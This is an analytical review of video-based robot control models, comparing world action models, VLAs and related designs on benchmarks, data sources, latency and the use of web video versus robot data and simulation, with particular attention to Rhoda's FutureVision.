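First-person video shows something much closer to a robot's job than most web video does. The camera points down at hands that are usually handling something, and the recording has no cuts. ZimaBlue's developers argue that animation, special effects and edited transitions in web video may weaken what a model learns about physical contact. The gains in the table are consistent with that, but the developers didn't test whether adding the same amount of web video would have helped as much.

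A small amount of closely related video can improve a robot's performance substantially. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), which describes DreamZero, reports that 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, with no record of their actions, improved performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms. That would raise a 40% success rate to about 57%.

Recordings that include the movements may be more useful still. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had an average success rate of 57.4%, and ZimaBlue had 49.5%. On tasks that combined several skills in ways missing from the training data, Xiaomi's model succeeded 32.1% of the time and ZimaBlue 16.5%. ZimaBlue was trained on 120,000 hours of first-person video and 6,000 hours of robot data. Xiaomi's model was trained on more than 100,000 hours recorded with handheld grippers,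 and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a further stage with over 10,000 hours of data from various robots. The models differ in other ways too, so the recorded movements may not explain the whole gap.

Rhoda's advantage is that it trains on more video. ZimaBlue's 120,000 hours amount to about 14 years of footage. If the "hundreds of years" Rhoda AI reports for its own model means 300, Rhoda used about 22 times as much as ZimaBlue and 2.6 times as much as DYNA-2. Rhoda's approach could therefore work even if an hour of web video teaches a robot much less than an hour of first-person video. To measure the difference, researchers could train one version of a model on web video and another on the same amount of first-person video, give both the same demonstrations, and compare them on a real robot.

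## How the design compares with other robot models

Many developers now build robot models on video, and they disagree about how much of the future a model has to generate before the robot moves. The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | What the model generates before the robot moves | Where the movement comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | No future images, though some models write down the next step | Current images and the instruction | π0.5 |
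| Whole-video planner | A video of the entire task | Software that makes the robot follow the video | Large Video Planner |
| Partial denoiser | A prediction that is still partly or entirely noise | Internal features of the video model | mimic-video |
| World action model | Future video and actions together | The same network, or two closely linked ones | LingBot-VA 2.0, Cosmos Policy, FLUX 3 Action, Praxis-1 |
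| Direct Video-Action model (DVA) | About half a second of finished video | A separate network that translates the video | FutureVision |

The boundaries between types of robot model are loose. The DVA fits NVIDIA's definition of a world action model, which is a policy that starts from a pre-trained video or world model and adapts it to predict how the scene changes and output matching actions. But most world action models generate movements alongside the video, while Rhoda's translator works from a finished prediction.

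1X's very similar system also pairs a video model with an inverse dynamics model. According to 1X's *From Video to Action*, the company trained its video model on web video, then on first-person video of people, and finally on recordings from its own robot.

*Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026) describes a research system with a similar loop but a different kind of translator. It predicts what the cameras on the robot's wrists will see. Each camera is fixed to the arm, so software can calculate the gripper's movement from the camera's movement through the predicted scene. The robot carries out the first few movements, then the system predicts again from new images.

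### VLAs

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a common point of comparison for video-based models, works in two steps. If the command is to clear a table, the model first generates a short written instruction, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller network attached to the model then generates a sequence of arm movements that fits the instruction and the current camera images. Neither network predicts future camera images.

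*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* argues that VLAs generalise well to new words and objects but struggle with unfamiliar movements in new surroundings. The VLA π0.5 does better in new surroundings than this suggests. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares it with video-based models on LIBERO-Plus, which alters simulated tasks in seven ways. π0.5 and the video-based LingBot-VA had both trained on a lot of robot data, but π0.5 succeeded 84.4% of the time overall and LingBot-VA 70.5%. With new backgrounds, π0.5 succeeded 94.1% of the time and LingBot-VA 40.9%. LingBot-VA did better when the camera position or the robot's starting position changed.

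VLAs can also learn from video of people. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues had people wear head cameras while doing four household tasks, and recorded three to five hours of each. Software tracked the people's hands in three dimensions, so the researchers could treat a hand as another type of robot gripper. They trained π0.5 on an equal mixture of these recordings and robot recordings of a related task, then tested it on something that only the people had demonstrated.

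Adding human video to the training data raised the robot's success rate at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. In the robot recordings, eggs were put into cartons without being sorted, while people in the human video sorted them by colour. Adding that video raised the robot's egg-sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%.

The human video helped only when the VLA had already trained on robot data from a wide range of tasks, places and robots, so the result also supports collecting robot data. Kareer and colleagues distinguish their recordings, which include hand movements, from video found on YouTube. They show that a VLA can learn physical skills from recordings of people, but not that it can learn them from the web video Rhoda uses.

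### Planning the whole task as a video

Large Video Planner did better than VLAs at unfamiliar tasks. It generates a video of the whole task before the robot starts. If the task is to open a drawer and take out a cup, the video shows both steps, and other software converts the video into movements.

One advantage of a complete video plan over FutureVision's half-second predictions is that a person or a program can check how it ends before the robot moves. But if a drawer sticks as the robot tries to open it, the rest of the video still shows an open drawer, and the robot needs a new plan. A developer could combine the two methods, using a long video to choose what to do and short predictions to control the movements.

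### Reading actions from unfinished video

mimic-video skips most of the work of generating video. Pai and colleagues built it from a ready-made video model with 2 billion parameters and an action network with about 500 million. It works as follows:

1. The video model receives the camera images and instruction, with random noise in place of the future frames.
2. It removes noise down to a chosen level, or leaves all of it in.
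3. The model processes the result once more, and the software takes the features from one of its middle layers.
4. The action network turns those features and the robot's joint positions into a sequence of movements.

It may seem odd that the features say anything about the future if step 2 leaves all the noise in. But the network also receives real past frames, and in training it had to output the noise minus the clean frame. When the input is nothing but noise, the output with the smallest average error is:

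f(ε, 1, past) = ε − (average of the possible next frames, given the past)

The network has to estimate what comes next to produce this output, so its features contain a forecast before it has generated a picture. An average forecast is most useful when the possible futures are similar, as they often are after post-training on one task. If the robot could go around a box on either side, the average would show both routes faintly. mimic-video's action network can still produce a movement along one route, because it generates movements by diffusion.

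On three sets of LIBERO tasks, mimic-video succeeded 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a VLA that the same researchers built in the style of π0.5. mimic-video matched the VLA's best score with a tenth of the robot data, and with one demonstration per task it succeeded 77% of the time. With a pair of humanoid hands, it succeeded 72.2% of the time at packing and 92.6% at handing over a package. The best competing policy succeeded 42.6% and 74.1% of the time, even though it had extra cameras on the wrists.

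The tenfold saving probably overstates the advantage over the strongest VLAs, because the researchers' own VLA lacked the broad robot pre-training that π0.5 had. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with such pre-training, scored 96.9% on the same LIBERO tasks, higher than mimic-video. When Zhou and colleagues tested π0.5 itself, it succeeded 91.5% of the time after ten demonstrations per task. A video-based model called FastWAM-Joint got the same score with five, which suggests a saving of about half.

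mimic-video also exchanges data for computation, using about 70 times as much computing per training step as the comparison VLA. Pai and colleagues consider this worthwhile because companies can buy more computing much more easily than expert demonstrations.

A robot model can skip video generation and still be slow. Even with a single pass, mimic-video takes 470 ms per prediction on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, and 1.3 seconds on a consumer chip. By Wooten's rounded figures, FutureVision generates half a second of complete video in about 250 ms. The hardware and models differ, but good engineering can matter as much as the number of denoising steps.

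### Generating video and actions together

LingBot-VA 2.0 has one network for video and another for actions, and the two exchange information in every layer. The video network predicts the next frames in compressed form, and the action network infers the movement that leads to them. Zhang and colleagues describe the DVA as closely aligned with their model, since both use a causal video model trained from scratch.

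They list two main differences. LingBot-VA 2.0's video network has 13 billion parameters but activates only about 1.9 billion for each piece of video, which saves computation. The model also has a compressor that preserves the meaning of a scene as well as its appearance. In a smaller model, replacing an ordinary video compressor with this one raised success on 50 simulated two-armed tasks from 78.0% to 86.6%, and from 76.0% to 83.1% when the scenes varied randomly. Zhang and colleagues say the DVA uses an ordinary compressor. If they are right, Rhoda may be able to improve its robots by changing the compressor, without more web video.

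LingBot-VA 2.0 averaged 93.6% on those simulated tasks, which are part of a benchmark called RoboTwin 2.0. π0.5 scored 79.8% and the first version of LingBot-VA scored 92.2%, so training from scratch and all the other changes together added only 1.4 points. Scores this high left little room for improvement, so the benchmark is a poor test of Rhoda's decision to train from scratch.

These models trained on 550 demonstrations per task. When Zhou and colleagues used only ten per task, the first LingBot-VA succeeded 3.9% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 33.9% of the time. FastWAM-Joint, which also generates complete video, succeeded 35.0% of the time. So video prediction doesn't automatically make a robot model data-efficient, and results from similar systems can't establish Rhoda's claim about ten hours of data.

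*Cosmos Policy* uses a single video network and encodes movements, expected images and estimates of success as extra frames, so the network needs no new parts. It did well against VLAs on a real robot. However, according to *Cosmos Policy*, that robot finishes each two-second movement before the model makes another prediction, so it can't correct itself as often as FutureVision can. *TAPESTRY* (2026) puts Cosmos Policy at about 0.2 predictions a second, which matches the five seconds it takes per prediction when it searches through several possible movements.

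Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduced a much faster model in September. The company, which makes image generators, adapted a network trained mainly on video, but also on images and audio. The model has 7 billion parameters and predicts 2.13 seconds of motion at a time. On an NVIDIA B200, a newer data-centre chip, the more accurate of two versions takes 0.048 seconds of computing per second of motion, or about 100 ms per prediction. The faster version takes about 32 ms per prediction, the same as π0.5, which predicts only one second of motion.

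Runway, which makes video generators, announced Praxis-1 in the same month and released it in November. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026), the model has 27 billion parameters, and anyone may download it, adapt it and sell products based on it. After further training on data from Google's older RT-1 robot, which was absent from its original training data, Praxis-1 succeeded in 80.0% of simulated tasks, compared with 52.4% for the original RT-1 policy.

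Praxis-1 has also run on a humanoid from Noble Machines. *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, after 30 minutes of examples, the robot cleared a disorganised pile of planks six times out of ten. That is a twentieth of the ten hours that Rhoda cites for a new task. A factory couldn't use a robot that fails four times in ten, but the result gives a rough idea of how well a recent open model works with very little data. Rhoda could make its own claim much more informative by publishing success rates after 30 minutes, two hours and ten hours.

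### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is NVIDIA's set of 120 simulated tasks for testing whether a single policy can do many different things. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Runway's result comes from 1,200 attempts, or ten per task if Runway divided them equally.

The table combines the scores that Black Forest Labs and Runway published in September and November 2026.

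| Model | Type | Parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 27 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| OASIS WAM | Vision-language model with a world action model | Not public | 39.0% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| Phoenix | Conventional planning with foundation models | Not public | 34.4% |
| BiMind v0.1 | VLA | Not public | 33.3% |
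| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |

The best models in the table generate video, but the design alone doesn't explain the ranking. DreamZero scored slightly below π0.5, which has less than a quarter as many parameters and dates from 2025. Praxis-1 is about eight times the size of π0.5 and much newer. Runway calls its model the best world action model on the leaderboard and better than every VLA with public weights, so a VLA with private weights could have a higher score.

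Small gaps between scores are also uncertain. If Praxis-1's score comes from one run, its 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points. Elsewhere on the same page, Black Forest Labs gives FLUX 3 Action's success rate as 42.2%, with a standard error of 0.36 points. Runway's lead over FLUX 3 Action is therefore probably real, but small. The best model in the table fails more than half the time.

FutureVision doesn't appear to have a public score on RoboLab-120 or any other standard benchmark. It isn't among the leading RoboLab entries, and Zhang and colleagues compare its design with their own without giving a score. Rhoda wouldn't have to release its model to take part, since OASIS WAM, Phoenix and BiMind are all closed.

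RoboLab tests models on a broad range of tasks, while Rhoda post-trains its model to do one job reliably, so FutureVision could score low and still be good at emptying boxes. But Rhoda also says that web video gives its model a general understanding of physical objects, and an independent test on many unfamiliar tasks would be a good way to check that.

### Does a robot need finished frames?

Mimic-video did best on average when it used features that its video model computed from pure noise, which is evidence against generating finished frames. Using these features also requires only one pass through the video model.

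In the same results, however, average success rose from 46.9% to 56.3% when Pai and colleagues chose the best noise level separately for each of four simulated tasks. This suggests that removing some noise helps with some tasks, but the scores move in steps of about 4.2 points, which implies only 24 attempts per task. With so few attempts, choosing the best of several settings would raise the average even if the noise level had no effect.

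Zhou and colleagues tested this much more directly by training two models on the same data, with the same video and action networks. In one, the action network could use the predicted future. The other also learned to predict video in training, but it controlled the robot without using the predicted future. They also built Simple-WAM, which passes pure noise through the video network once and gives the resulting features to the action network.

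| Test | No future | Complete video | One pass over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar simulated tasks | 96.9% | 97.8% | Not listed |
| Altered scenes | 53.8% | 67.7% | 79.5% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 88.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Unseen tasks | 2.1% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Unseen tasks, after training on video of them without actions | 5.9% | 69.9% | 73.6% |
| Computing time per prediction | 62 ms | 287 ms | 75 ms |

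Ignoring the future made little difference on familiar tasks but a large difference in every other test. Simple-WAM, however, did at least as well as the model that generated complete video, and was almost four times as fast. The researchers think altered scenes cause errors in the generated frames, which then mislead the action network, a problem that features from pure noise avoid.

On one set of tasks, replacing the noise with zeros reduced success on unseen tasks from 97.2% to 9.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to the video network's training, in which it always received noisy frames in the positions for future frames.

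Tests on a real two-armed robot gave similar results. Training on video of an unseen task, without action data, raised Simple-WAM's success rate from 2.2% to 87.8%. The model that generated complete video reached 68.9%, and the one that ignored the future reached 10.0%. However, the main comparison used only one video network, with 5 billion parameters and no broad robot pre-training. Zhou and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the results hold for larger models.

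One objection to a single pass is that it produces an average of possible futures rather than one definite future. *iWAM* (2026) describes a possible answer. Its video model learns to turn each noise sample into a particular future in one step. In training, the software works backwards from a recorded future to the noise that would produce it, and the action network learns from the video model's features for that one-step prediction. To control a robot, the system draws a new noise sample, runs the video model once and passes its features to the action network. Those features should therefore describe one route around the box rather than a blend of both.

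*AdaPolicy* (October 2026) goes further and removes future images from training as well. Its policy learns to predict the next sequence of movements and the one after that, which forces it to look ahead. *AdaPolicy* argues that this is enough to give a robot foresight. Even if this is true, Rhoda would still have a reason to predict video, because doing so lets its model learn from web videos. A policy trained like AdaPolicy's can't learn from them directly, since they contain no record of robot movements.

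Rhoda favors complete frames partly for data reasons, since the same translator works across tasks. A translator that reads complete frames could also keep working after Rhoda retrains the video model, as long as the new frames look similar. One that reads the model's internal features would need retraining, because those features would change.

Finished frames also let engineers and software check the model's predictions. Engineers can have mimic-video finish a prediction to inspect it, but doing so every time would remove most of the computational savings from leaving predictions unfinished.

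Slowness was once the best argument against generating complete video, but that argument is getting weaker. The faster version of FLUX 3 Action predicts video and actions together in a single step, though it is less accurate, scoring 38.3% on RoboLab-120 compared with 42.2% for the slower version. Simple-WAM avoided such a loss, perhaps because it speeds up only the video generation and still takes ten steps to generate the movements.

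A similar saving could still help Rhoda's robot react faster. If the time per prediction fell by the same factor as in Zhou's experiment, from 250 ms to about 65 ms, the robot's reaction time would fall from 250–500 ms to about 65–130 ms. A dropped cup would fall about 2 to 8 cm before the robot could respond, instead of 31 cm or more. Rhoda would have to train a new translator to try this, since the current one works from predicted video.

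The survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds no universal rule about whether a robot should predict the future while it works. The controlled results suggest that the action network needs some forecast to cope with unfamiliar conditions, but seldom needs finished frames. For Rhoda, finished frames are useful mainly because they keep the translator separate and the predictions visible.

### Web video, robot data or simulation?

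Runway has the most direct evidence for Rhoda's belief that a video model can learn from footage without robots in it. *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) describes training one model from scratch on web video and another on video of teleoperated robots, then training both further. Robots placed objects an average of 16.1 cm from the target with the web-video model and 16.0 cm with the robot-video model, a negligible difference.

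The comparison treats robot recordings only as a source of video, so it doesn't show how much the recorded movements would add. An error of 16 cm is also far too large for most factory work, and the two sources might not remain equal at the precision a customer needs.

Zhou's experiments support another part of Rhoda's approach. The robot learned new tasks from video without recorded actions, as long as the action network could use the predicted future. But the simulated videos showed the same robot doing the tasks, so the model didn't have to transfer skills from people to a machine.

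The best evidence that robot data helps comes from a similar experiment in NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, which compares two policies that had the same recipe, data and computing budget in their final stage of training. The policy that started from the basic Cosmos 3 model succeeded in 28.1% of RoboLab attempts. The policy that started from a version also trained on action data from several fields succeeded in 36.8%.

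NVIDIA credits the improvement to the model's architecture, but the action data are a simpler explanation because they were the stated difference between the starting models. Without those data, Cosmos 3 did no better than π0.5, a good VLA that scored 28.0%, so video pre-training alone did not give it an advantage.

Robots trained on large collections of hand movements are also among the most capable. Ars Technica reported that Generalist's GEN-1 reached 99% reliability on jobs such as folding boxes, and Xiaomi's model did better than ZimaBlue on simulated kitchen tasks. Neither result shows how much the data contributed, but Rhoda has not published comparable success rates.

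The published results support training on both web video and recorded robot movements. Web video is cheaper and more varied, while models learn how to control a body from recorded movements. LingBot-VA 2.0's developers emphasise learning from web video, but even they trained it on thousands of hours of robot data. Rhoda's most distinctive claim is that it needs much less robot data than its competitors. Testing this would require adding a few thousand hours of robot recordings to FutureVision's training and measuring how much the robots improve. Little improvement would be strong evidence that the model had already learned most of what it needed from web video.

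Simulation is a third source, often combined with reinforcement learning. The simulated robot tries a task, software scores the result, and training makes successful movements more likely. The robot can fail safely while practising and may become better than a human operator, which is difficult with imitation alone.

In 2019, OpenAI used simulation to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. The policy that controlled the fingers trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulations with varying friction, object sizes and lighting. A standard algorithm chose which faces to turn. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, but in only 20% with the hardest scrambles.

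A rigid cube is easier to simulate than a torn cardboard box full of loose bearings. Someone also has to build each simulated task and define what counts as success, whereas web video already shows a wide range of objects. Simulation therefore looks most promising for walking and handling rigid parts, while web video looks most promising for handling soft or varied packaging, which is closer to the work Rhoda has demonstrated.

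A robot company can also combine these methods. A robot that starts with random movements will almost never empty a box, so it has almost no successes to learn from. A policy trained on video and demonstrations could provide those first successes, and reinforcement learning could then make the policy faster and more reliable. Zhang and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a possible next step for LingBot-VA, because a model may not learn enough about control from passively watching video. No published test seems to compare web-video pre-training with simulated practice on the same real task and the same budget.
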